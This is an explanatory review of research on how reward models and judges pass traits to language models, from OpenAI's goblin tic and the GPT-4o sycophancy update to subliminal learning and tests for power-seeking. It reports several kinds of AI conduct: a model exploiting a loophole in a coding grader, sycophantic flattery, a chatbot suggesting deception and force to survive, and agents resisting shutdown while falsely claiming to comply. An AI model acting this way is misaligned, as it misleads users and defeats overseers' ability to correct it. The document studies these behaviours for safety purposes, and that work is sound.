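Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread under controlled conditions in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models without a scorer, using answers that always mentioned a goblin and a different system prompt for each model. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit appeared mostly under that prompt, where goblins were 62 percentage points more common than under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread to other prompts. The Qwen model mentioned goblins in 56 percent of answers under the training prompt and 39 percent under others.

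This evidence suggests that training under the Nerdy prompt alone shouldn't have spread the goblin habit much to other prompts, but earlier training can change that. In another experiment, models that learned the habit only under a particular prompt mentioned goblins in 0.4 percent of answers under other prompts. When Zhao and colleagues first taught the habit with no system prompt, the rate under those other prompts was 46 percent, and further training under the particular prompt raised it to 68 percent. Once the habit is part of a model's default behaviour, training it in one context can strengthen it in others.

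Reinforcement learning may also spread habits across prompts more readily than imitation does. The same researchers used GRPO to train a Qwen model on coding problems with a loophole in the grading program, under a prompt that called it an expert Python programmer. After training, the model exploited the loophole in 50 percent of its answers under that prompt, 42 percent with no system prompt, and 54 percent under a prompt that told it not to. The habit spread even though no one reused the model's answers as training examples. However, acting as a programmer may be closer to the model's default behaviour than acting as a nerdy mentor, which would make the spread easier.

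### How reused answers kept the habit going

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that begins when training rewards a playful style and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word. The model then uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training. Developers use some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to produce the word. The next round of reinforcement learning can then start with a model that already uses the word more often.

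When developers reuse the answers as training examples, the model learns to copy the word along with everything else in them, so the habit no longer depends on the reward. If they keep an answer but drop the Nerdy prompt that led to it, the model learns to mention goblins in ordinary conversation. OpenAI doesn't say whether this happened. The KL penalty can't undo the habit afterwards, because it keeps the model close to a starting model that now mentions goblins too.

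A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet outside that personality it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This fits the loop well, since the Nerdy prompt can't have directly caused these mentions. But GPT-5.5 may also have trained on the Nerdy reward itself, and OpenAI doesn't separate that effect from the loop's.

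In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. This removed the prompt behind two thirds of the mentions but didn't change the model. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing the creature words. The account doesn't report how often a model trained with both changes mentions goblins.

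These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the full wording, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for people who like the goblins.

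A word filter only works once someone knows which words to look for. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI caught this habit because it involved a single noun that anyone can search for. A change in how often a model uses a tool, or in how it frames an ambiguous question, would be much harder to notice. The essay suggests that undetected cases are far more common than detected ones, which is plausible, though nobody has counted them.

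One possible remedy doesn't require knowing the trait in advance. Zhao and colleagues trained the model under a system prompt and added a KL penalty on changes to its behaviour without one. In the goblin experiment where the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut the Qwen model's rate under other prompts from 39 to 4.5 percent, but the rate under the training prompt didn't fall.

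### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea "has potential". By Sunday, two days later, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

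OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), explained that the update had combined several changes, including ones to memory, the freshness of the data and the use of feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an "early assessment".

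Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering reply 0.3 points lower than a frank one, and the ratings reward scores it 0.5 points higher. If the primary reward has 90 percent of the weight and the ratings reward has 10 percent, the flattering reply scores 0.22 points lower overall. If the weights shift to 60 and 40 percent, it scores 0.02 points higher, although neither scorer has changed. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights or said how it turned ratings into a reward, though it presumably trained a model to predict the ratings.

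The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI found no problem in its standard evaluations, and in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users, people liked the update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users were also more likely to come back to it daily. But the A/B tests included thumbs ratings, so they partly measured the same approval that the new reward encouraged, and a model that had learned to earn approval through flattery would do well on them.

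OpenAI's safety evaluations mostly tested for harm by malicious users, and none of its release tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

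Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat personality, reliability and deception problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It planned to add an optional early testing phase, give more weight to hands-on testing, and describe known limitations with each update. In its first account, OpenAI had also promised changes to training, including more weight on long-term satisfaction. It did not say in either account whether it kept the ratings reward.

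### How much the ratings explain

Hill and Valentino-DeVries state the cause more firmly than OpenAI does. They report that staff examined what went into the update and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither they nor OpenAI describes a version trained with all the other changes but without the ratings reward.

The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. If the ratings reward was new in April, it can't explain the restored version's behaviour. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, understood the April update to be the first in which OpenAI had added such a reward, and considered it risky. But OpenAI said in its first account that it uses thumbs ratings to teach its models in general,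 so earlier versions may have learned from them in another way.

Sycophancy can also begin before any such reward is applied. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models on three benchmarks at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. It used DPO or a similar method, without a separate scorer. The result therefore helps explain how a model like the restored one could already be sycophantic, but it is less useful for explaining why the April update was worse.

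Whether people's approval rewards sycophancy depends on who gives it and what they are judging. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined users' votes from Chatbot Arena. The preferred answer validated the user more than the other answer in 28.4 percent of cases and less in 19.8 percent, a gap of 8.6 points. On moral or interpersonal claims that their grader judged invalid, the gap grew to 23.4 points. In a dataset that researchers collected from annotators in five countries to study diverse values, the gap on such claims was −2.3 points. The Chatbot Arena votes are probably closer to thumbs ratings than the annotators' choices are, since both the votes and thumbs ratings come from users judging a chatbot as they use it.

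The same researchers tested how a judge's instructions affect the model it trains. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They used GRPO to train a small Llama model with judges whose criteria either emphasized or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the values emphasized agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with them suppressed. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. So a judge with well-meant criteria can make a model more sycophantic, but the effect here was small, even though the values were chosen to produce it.

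### An accidental preference and an accurate one

The goblin reward favored mentions of creatures, which was incidental to its purpose. OpenAI wanted a nerdy style, and a scorer that didn't favor creatures could have encouraged that style just as well. The ratings reward, by contrast, favored flattery because it reflected what users approved of in the moment, and users approve of flattery. Even a scorer that predicted their ratings perfectly would have rewarded it.

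The goblins are therefore the better example of the hypothesis, while the GPT-4o update is closer to a case of asking for the wrong thing. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because OpenAI did ask for playfulness and goblin metaphors are playful. The cases are also connected, because one remedy OpenAI announced for GPT-4o was a choice of default personalities, and training for such a feature later produced the goblins.

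The goblins appeared in contexts where the reward didn't apply, so the verbal habit was broad. But OpenAI reports no sign that the model steered conversations towards goblins or tried to bring anything about, as it would if it had a drive. Sycophancy is a better candidate for a drive, because pleasing the user is an outcome that a model could pursue by different means in different conversations. However, a model that had only picked up many separate habits of agreeable phrasing could behave the same way, and OpenAI's accounts don't distinguish between the two.

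## Traits carried by scores that show no trace of them

OpenAI could trace the goblins because the rewarded answers contained the word "goblin". But a preference can also pass from one model to another through text that contains no sign of it. In 2026, two groups found that this happened even when the first model only ranked or scored what the second one wrote.

### Number lists that carry a favourite animal

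In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its own version of the experiment, in which the prompt lists 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and the teacher continues with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. The experimenters discard answers that contain anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, with no mention of owls. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

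The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues used 25,800 lists from a teacher told to love cats. A student named the cat 3 percent of the time when all its parameters could change, and 87 percent of the time when trained with the most restrictive setting of low-rank adaptation, a method that limits how each weight matrix can change. They suspect that a restricted student has to fit the lists with a simple change, and that simple changes also transfer the love of cats.

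Part of the signal can be in how often each number appears. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced every number in a set of lists with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These scrambled lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in small Pythia models. They kept 5 to 36 percent in OLMo, another family of open models, so the order of the numbers must matter more in OLMo.

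### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the fact that teacher and student start from the same parameters. Suppose the teacher differs from the original model by a small parameter change t. On number prompts this changes its outputs by about J t, where the matrix J converts small parameter changes into output changes. Now train a fresh copy of the original model to match those outputs. In the simplest case, with a squared-error loss, its first step is proportional to JᵀJ t. The product of that step with t is

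t · (JᵀJ t) = |J t|²

which can't be negative. The step therefore has a component along t, and t is the change that produced the love of owls. The prompts can be about anything, as long as t affects the outputs on them.

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, work out when a student's step δ brings it closer to the teacher:

change in squared distance = |δ|² − 2 δ · t

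If t has length 1 and the student takes a step of length 0.1 at a cosine of 0.2 to t, the squared distance changes by 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. A step at right angles to t would increase it by 0.01. The effect also occurred in models that process images, where training on numbers for an unrelated shape-counting task made them choose a target animal more often, by up to about 10 percentage points.

If the student starts from different parameters, its J is also different, and the product no longer has a guaranteed sign. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between independently initialized models. Tang and colleagues found some, but much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students ended with a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student, and the median gain among these was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed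 in both their initial parameters and the order of their pretraining data, only 19 percent exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds evidence that accidental links inside the shared parameters carry the trait. Adding the same random noise to the teacher's and the student's weights strengthened transfer, although the noise itself barely changed their preferences.

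### From text to labels

In all of these experiments the student imitates text that the teacher wrote, but a scorer usually supplies much less information. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) therefore had a neutral student write the lists and used the biased model only to choose between them. Both models were copies of Qwen 2.5 7B.

The student wrote five continuations for each number prompt. The judge then read each one under two system prompts, one neutral and one telling it that it loved, say, cats. The score of a list y is

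Δs(y) = log p(y | "you love cats") − log p(y | neutral)

where p is the probability that the judge gives to the list. A positive score means that the list is more probable when the judge has the cat prompt. The highest-scoring of the five lists became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. The paper describes this as one bit per comparison, but choosing a best and a worst list out of five conveys up to about 4.3 bits.

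The experimenters trained one student on these labels and another with the labels swapped, so it learned to favour the lists the judge had ranked lowest. If the labels carry the preference, the swapped student should become less likely to favour cats. A control student was trained on labels made with the neutral prompt alone. All the students then answered multiple-choice questions about their favourite animal, choosing from cat, lion, panda, phoenix and penguin.

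The table shows the results with DPO, which trains directly on comparisons. Shifts are relative to the control and are presumably in percentage points of probability, though the paper gives no unit. The last column shows results for students that imitated a biased teacher's own lists.

| Judge's animal | Normal labels | Swapped labels | Difference | Imitating a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | +6.52 |
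| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | +1.40 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | +4.64 |

The opposite shifts for cats and lions are good evidence that the labels carried the preference. The paper also reports that labels had a larger effect than imitation for both animals. For cats, this is true only when the effect is measured as the distance between the normal and swapped students, since the shift from the control was slightly smaller with labels than with imitation. Pandas showed almost no effect, with the normal student favouring them more than the swapped one did on only 52 percent of the questions.

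Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred lists alone gave much smaller differences of 1.22 for cats, 2.26 for lions and 1.35 for pandas. The trained students then wrote new lists, which the judge labelled for a second round. After that round, the differences grew to 1.92, 3.72 and 1.92 with supervised fine-tuning but shrank to 8.24, 9.58 and 0.18 with DPO. The claim that repeated rounds strengthen the effect therefore holds only for supervised fine-tuning.

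If a judge is told to love lions, the student's preference for lions should change more than its preference for any other animal. This happened reliably only when the experimenters replaced the number prompt with the instruction "Produce numbers" during scoring, and they still describe consistency across animals as a challenge. A similar problem occurs when a student imitates a teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) ranked 30 traits of the same kind by how much their probability rose. In 678 of 900 evaluations (75 percent), another trait, often a related one, gained more than the teacher's own. A student may therefore pick up a preference related to the one its teacher or judge had.

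A more practical weakness is that Magistrali and colleagues read the judge's internal probabilities, whereas most judges write a verdict. When they asked the judge which of two lists better matched its "inner preferences", the effect was weaker and often reversed. With a judge biased only by its prompt, the normal student favoured the target animal more than the swapped student did on 0 percent of the questions for cats, 12 percent for lions and 34 percent for pandas, where chance would give 50 percent. A judge biased through training gave better results for lions and pandas, but not for cats.

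Logit-linear selection uses the same kind of score to choose comparisons from an ordinary preference dataset. It keeps the pairs in which a biasing prompt most raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the selected pairs look unrelated to the trait, but that training on them with DPO transfers it, even to models unrelated to the one used for selection. Feng and colleagues found that a larger β, which in DPO holds the student closer to its starting model, made this transfer stronger, and that a small β prevented it. For each setting they reported the learning rate that produced the most transfer, so a developer who chooses the rate for another purpose might see a different pattern. Still, developers can't assume that a high β will keep such traits out.

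### Reinforcement learning from scores alone

Magistrali and colleagues subtracted a neutral judge's score to isolate the effect of the animal prompt. Developers have no reason to do this, and their judges' scores mostly reflect things other than a hidden preference. Kim and Choi tested whether a student that learns from the judge's full score can still pick up such a preference.

The students were a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion. Each wrote lists of either invented words or numbers such as 3.14. The judge was the same model as the student, but with a preference for one animal, given to it by a system prompt or by fine-tuning on 400 examples. The reward for a list was the log probability the judge assigned to it. The experimenters trained the student for 80 steps with GRPO, which standardizes the scores within each group of eight attempts. A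 list that contained an animal's name or broke another rule got the lowest reward in its group.

A student's feelings about elephants, so to speak, can drift during such training for reasons unrelated to the judge's animal. Kim and Choi therefore ran the training in pairs. Both runs began with the same parameters and prompts, but one judge preferred elephants and the other, for example, tigers. They measured

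B = average of [ log p("elephant") − log p("tiger") ]

over 40 test sentences in which the student names a favourite animal. Transfer is half the difference between the two runs' changes in B:

S = ½ × (change in B with the elephant judge − change in B with the tiger judge)

The comparison is needed because both students often move in the same direction. In one set of runs with otters and beavers, students trained with the otter judge moved away from otters by 0.096 on average, while those trained with the beaver judge moved away by 0.139. That gives S = +0.022, in the direction of the judges' preferences. Without the beaver-judge runs, the otter judge would have seemed to make its students like otters less.

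Two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals make 48 combinations. Two combinations failed because the student rarely followed the rules for the lists. Each of the other 46 had 8 to 28 pairs of runs. Transfer was detectable in 17 of them at a 5 percent false-discovery rate, so about one of the 17 might be a false alarm. One more narrowly missed this threshold. In all 18, the student's preference moved in the judge's direction. Six of the 18 used lists of numbers, which can't contain any part of an animal's name.

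The lists contained no trace of the animals, with a partial exception in one cell. Early in training, 13 to 18 percent of the Qwen model's lists in that cell contained words such as "squishy" and "gooey", which the slug judge scored higher. The other 17 results still held without that cell.

The effect is tiny. S averaged 0.035 across the 18 cells, which changes the ratio of the two names' probabilities by a factor of e^(2 × 0.035), or about 1.07. If a student trained with the tiger judge gave both names equal probability, one trained with the elephant judge would favour "elephant" by about 51.7 to 48.3.

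### Four stages between the judge and the answer

Kim and Choi divide the route into four stages, called emission, absorption, transfer and behaviour.

Emission means the animal affects the judge's scores. It was measured by comparing how much scores differed between judges with different animals and between judges with the same animal but different prompts or training runs. Scores differed about 40 percent more with different animals for invented words, and about 10 percent more for numbers. Emission was detectable in 45 of the 46 cells.

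The judges scored lists of invented words higher when the words shared letters with the name of the judge's animal. For lists of numbers, naming an animal in the prompt shifted the judge's preference towards larger or smaller numbers. The shift was unrelated to the animals' real sizes, and the order of the animals by shift differed between Llama and Qwen.

These preferences for letters and numbers depend little on whether the judge is told to love or hate the animal. Kim and Choi repeated six cells with judges told to hate the animal, and three still showed transfer towards it. In one Qwen cell, S was +0.053 with judges told to hate otters or beavers and +0.038 with judges told to love them. When the prompt named both animals and only swapped which one the judge liked, emission fell to a fifth or less, and the remaining transfer was too weak to establish. Much of what transfers is thus an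 association with the animal's name, which is a weaker result than a judge passing on its likes and dislikes.

Absorption concerns whether the favoured lists actually move the student. Imagine nudging the student's parameters so that it prefers elephants to tigers slightly more. Some lists would become more probable and others less. Let k(c) be this change for list c. The relation also works in reverse, because both effects depend on the same product of gradients: reinforcing a list with a positive k makes the student prefer elephants slightly more. For the first training step this gives

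S₁ ≈ η Σ d(c) k(c) = η × N × corr(d, k) × σ_d × σ_k

where d(c) is half the difference between the two judges' standardized scores for the list, η is the learning rate, N is the 256 lists in the step, and σ_d and σ_k are standard deviations. In words, the preference moves in proportion to the covariance between what the judges disagree about and what makes the student like elephants. Absorption is the correlation in this formula. The large part of the score that both judges share mostly cancels out of d, which is how a signal making up only 0.4 to 4 percent of the judges' total effect can survive.

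In a direct test of the link through letters, replacing a neutral letter in a list with "o" or "t", which occur in "otter" but not in "beaver", tended to raise both the otter judge's relative score and k.

Absorption can also be negative, meaning that the judge's scores initially push the student away from the judge's animal. Across the 35 cells where the researchers could average over eight judges, absorption correlated with final transfer at 0.49, but there were many exceptions. For example, the cell with the highest absorption, 0.42, showed almost no transfer after 16 pairs of runs.

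One reason is that the formula describes only the first step. In the transfer stage the small pushes have to add up, but each student writes different lists, and k changes too. The final result of a single pair of runs varies by about 0.03 by chance, which is as large as a typical effect. Longer training may also undo the effect. In one cell trained for 160 steps, S peaked at 0.100 near step 48 and fell to 0.018 by the end.

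The last stage, behaviour, is a change in the student's answers. The researchers sampled answers in twelve cells and found a shift towards the judge's animal in two, of about 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. Neither shift is convincing given that they tested twelve cells, and in another cell the answers shifted the other way.

A student can acquire a preference without changing its answers if the preference hardly affects the word form that begins an answer. Llama students trained on numbers showed more than twice as much transfer with sloths and lemurs as with warblers and slugs, but only the warbler–slug students changed their choices. Their shift extended to the capitalized singular, "Warbler", which begins a direct answer. In the sloth–lemur runs, the corresponding form hardly changed.

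### Removing the difference between the judges

To test whether the judge's animal really causes the change, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges and trained on

reward = c + α s

Here c is the average of the two scores, and s is the score from the run's own judge minus the other judge's score, divided by two. At α = 1, this is the ordinary reward. At α = 0, both students receive the same reward, which does not distinguish one animal from the other.

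They set α to 0 in two cells, which reduced S from +0.073 to −0.034 in one and from +0.089 to +0.004 in the other, while the students moved about as far from their starting policies as before. This rules out the measured transfer being simply a side effect of training on such lists. But at α = 0 the two runs differ only in their random samples, so S should average zero by design. Doubling the difference is a more demanding test. It raised S to +0.118 in the first cell and lowered it to +0.045 in the second, and with eight pairs of runs neither change was distinguishable from chance.

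The transfer also survived in both cells when the experimenters replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values that kept only their order, and in the one cell where they tried subtracting the starting model's log-probability from the score. Limiting how far the policy moves may not help much either, because some students showed transfer after a KL divergence of only about 0.09.

### Judges built on other models

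The researchers detected no transfer in any of the 46 cells when they paired Llama students with Qwen judges and Qwen students with Llama judges. They then took eight cells that had previously shown transfer and replaced the judge with an 8-billion-parameter model from each family in turn. They detected no transfer in any of these 16 combinations, even though half of them used a judge from the student's own family.

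These judges expressed the preference about as strongly as before, but they favoured different lists. Their preferences had a correlation of at most 0.12 with those of the student's own model. The only thing that judges from both families had in common involved the letters of the animals' names. Averaged over all 46 cells, S fell from 0.016 to 0.002, with a confidence interval from −0.001 to 0.005. A small effect may remain, but it is probably less than a third of the original.

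This is reassuring for developers whose scorer comes from a different model than the policy, but less so for those who build the scorer from a copy of the policy, as Ye, Dong and colleagues did with their discriminator. Even then, the reward in Kim and Choi's experiments is unusually detailed. A judge that grades answers from 1 to 10 would produce many ties, which carry no information about which list it favours.

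Traits can pass between unrelated models when the training signal is richer. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text and learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. The students picked up the teacher's animal preference whether or not they shared its starting parameters. The text mentioned no animals, but the probabilities covered the animals' names. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely words, removing those names from the training signal eliminated almost all transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

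The comparisons chosen by logit-linear selection also come from ordinary text, which can contain faint hints of a trait that random numbers can't. Feng and colleagues report that in a related experiment, where teachers answered everyday questions, people and language models could often identify the hidden preference from the answers. So there may be two effects, one that works through accidental links and needs closely matched models, and another that works through hints a sufficiently careful reader could find.

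### Judges that prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers

Kim and Choi also gave judges traits that a developer would want to avoid. For example, they told one judge "You love being rude" and told the judge in the paired run that it loved being polite. The other pairs of traits were harsh and gentle, and persuasive and neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. The three pairs of traits, two students and two kinds of list made twelve combinations, each with 40 pairs of runs.

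By the end of training, six cells showed a detectable shift in how the students described their own manner. Four shifted toward the judge's manner and two away from it. The largest shift was in the Qwen model with invented words, where the harsh judge's students described themselves as harsher than the gentle judge's students did. The average difference was 0.95 times the standard deviation across pairs of runs, so the direction was fairly consistent, but the students had not necessarily become much harsher.

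The effect on answers was again small. The experimenters gave the students 80 forced-choice items about their manner and used the answer probabilities to calculate which answer they would choose. In three cells, all with Qwen students, these implied choices shifted in the judge's direction by at most one percentage point, which is less than one of the 80 items. In two other cells, they shifted in the opposite direction by up to 0.8 points.

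The results for rudeness are particularly mixed. With invented words, the rude judge's Qwen students became more likely to describe themselves as rude during training, but the shift was no longer detectable by the end. With numbers, the main measure shifted away from rudeness, while the implied choices shifted toward it.

Kim and Choi call the transfer of these traits a safety risk, and they propose measuring emission and absorption before training to anticipate some of it. Their evidence shows that a judge can shift a student's description of itself without scoring any text about manners. However, they tested only what the students said about themselves, and a model that is slightly more likely to call itself harsh may still treat users as it did before.

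The direction of the shift can also depend on when training stops. In the number runs, the persuasive judge's Qwen students had shifted towards persuasiveness at steps 8 and 16, but away from it by step 64.

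## Whether a wish for survival or power can arrive this way

A wish to stay switched on or to gain power would be much more serious than a habit of mentioning goblins. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic looked for signs of such a wish in their own scorers. Their test is still the most direct measurement, since nobody seems to have published a comparable one for newer scorers.

### What Anthropic's scorers favoured

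In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked a chatbot trained only for helpfulness how it would stop others from taking something essential to its survival. Its suggestions included secrecy, deception and a willingness to "use force if necessary". The question calls for a list of strategies, and a scorer trained on human ratings of helpfulness would probably favour an answer that gives one, so the suggestions may have had little to do with a wish to survive.

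They tested preference models, Anthropic's term for reward models, on nine sets of questions to see what scorers reward more generally. Seven sets cover stated desires to have power, survive, self-replicate, avoid being shut down, keep options open, gain more options, and have an identity of one's own. The other two cover discomfort at lacking power and a taste for risk. A typical question is whether the assistant would say that it ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its goals. "Yes" counts as the risky answer and "No" as the harmless one.

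The harmless-response win rate is the share of questions on which the preference model scores the harmless answer higher than the risky one. Random scores would give a win rate of 50 percent on most sets, but 45 percent on the survival set, because some of its questions have more than one risky answer.

A win rate doesn't show how large the score differences are. Suppose a preference model scores the harmless answer 0.1 points higher on 70 percent of the questions and the risky answer 0.5 points higher on the rest. The harmless answers have a 70 percent win rate, but the risky answers score 0.08 points higher on average.

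Kundu and colleagues compared three preference models with 175 billion parameters. One had learned from human feedback on helpfulness, and another from human feedback on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The third had learned to reject five of the traits through constitutional AI, in which a language model chooses between answers according to written principles. As expected from its training, the third model did much better on these tests than the other two. The models trained on human feedback were therefore less reliable at rejecting such statements, but the comparison doesn't establish that the feedback taught them to favour power.

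The size of the preference model also mattered. The researchers trained models of 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters on the same comparisons against the five traits. Performance jumped between 52 and 175 billion parameters instead of improving steadily with size, although the 52-billion-parameter model already did reasonably well on desires for survival and power and on risk-taking. The improvement could be more gradual than it looks, because the researchers tested no sizes in between. The jump also disappeared when a larger chatbot wrote the training answers, because even the largest preference model then never did very well. Still, a scorer can evidently fail to reject statements like these even after training on data that favors rejecting them. Many public reward models have around 8 billion parameters, although parameter counts from 2023 are a poor guide to what today's models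 can do.

### Changing the scorer and keeping the rest

The same researchers also tried replacing the principles about particular traits with a general one, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The resulting "good for humanity" preference model did nearly as well on several of the nine sets. It was weakest on self-identity, where it chose the harmless answer nearly 60 percent of the time.

They then used reinforcement learning to train three policies from the same starting chatbot on the same prompts, changing only the scorer. The first scorer was the good-for-humanity model. The second was a version of it that had also learned from human feedback on helpfulness. The third had learned from the same helpfulness feedback and from a standard list of principles about harm.

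On 65 questions that an earlier chatbot had repeatedly answered badly, both good-for-humanity policies expressed much less desire for things like power and survival than the third policy. When the researchers repeated the question about something essential for survival, the third policy's typical answer still included "Building up my own power". A preference model trained against the five traits graded these answers, and it may miss some of the same problems the scorers miss. But separate multiple-choice tests also showed statistically significant improvements on power-seeking, survival instinct, wealth-seeking and coordination with other AIs.

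This is good evidence that a scorer can change what a policy says it wants. The change also went further than the principles required. The good-for-humanity policies answered "No" to almost any statement of belief or preference, even one about welcoming immigrants. In longer answers, they explained that an AI system should not express opinions on such matters. They seem to have learned to disclaim preferences in general, so a distaste for power was at most part of what they learned.

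The scorer in this experiment was deliberately made to disfavour stated desires. A scorer that accidentally favoured them should be able to make them more common, since the mathematics of training is the same in both directions and the starting chatbot probably already produced some such statements. But Kundu and colleagues did not train a policy on such a scorer, and they measured only what the policies said. They stress that they don't assume conversational AI systems have desires.

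### Newer tests of finished models

Christian and colleagues made the closest recent measurement of this in scorers. They found that a Llama-based reward model gave "freedom" a high score as the best thing in general, but this doesn't show that it would also score an AI's wish for its own freedom highly.

Most newer tests examine finished models instead. *Utility Engineering* (2025) measured how closely models' preferences between outcomes matched the amount of power each outcome gave them. The match was moderately high for power that doesn't rely on force, and it didn't change with the model's capability. More capable models mostly preferred to avoid coercive power. Some models also showed a moderate preference for outcomes that would spread AIs similar to themselves.

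Researchers have also tested for self-preservation in models' decisions. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models 1,000 decisions about replacing one AI system with another that scored slightly better on benchmarks. Each model made every decision twice, once in the role of the current system and once as the proposed replacement. A model's self-preservation rate is the share of decisions in which it rejected the upgrade in the first role and recommended it in the second. The rates ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4, and thirteen models had rates above 40 percent.

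A model that simply argues for whichever side the prompt assigns it would also get a high rate. Reasoning before answering cut the rate of one small Qwen model from 85.6 to 41.6 percent, which is more consistent with the model hastily adopting its assigned role than with a deep attachment to survival.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do as well as what they say. Its benchmark has 142 scenarios in which a simulated person leaves an AI agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown or hand its work to a replacement. Across 15 models, the agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse such an outcome in 26.4 percent of episodes. The rate was 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon and 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents resisted most often when the decision was about giving up access or computing power, in 69 percent of episodes.

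None of these newer results identifies the cause, because the models differ in their pretraining text, example answers, tasks and scorers. No one has trained copies of the same policy with different scorers and then run them through SurvAIval.

### What would count as a drive

A model's statements alone are weak evidence of whether it wants to survive. In 43 percent of the self-preservation cases in SurvAIval, the agent seemed to comply in conversation, but its action log showed that it never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that RLHF may teach models to deny wanting to survive without changing how they decide. If so, a scorer that penalizes stated desires could make a real tendency toward self-preservation harder to find.

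The word "drive" would be justified if a policy kept itself running by different means in many situations unlike its training. An agent that always gives the same warning that a shutdown would destroy context may have only a verbal habit. If it gives the warning in one situation and silently skips the shutdown command in another, its tendency to keep itself running is broader.

It would also help to know what the policy gives up to stay running. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes finding dilemmas in which a model consistently chooses the same option, then changing them so that choosing that option threatens the model's survival. If the model now switches, survival has outweighed whatever decided the choice before. For power, the framework includes both tasks in which power would be useful and scenarios with no obvious task. If a model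 chooses power when it has no obvious task, that choice is harder to explain as only a means of finishing its work.

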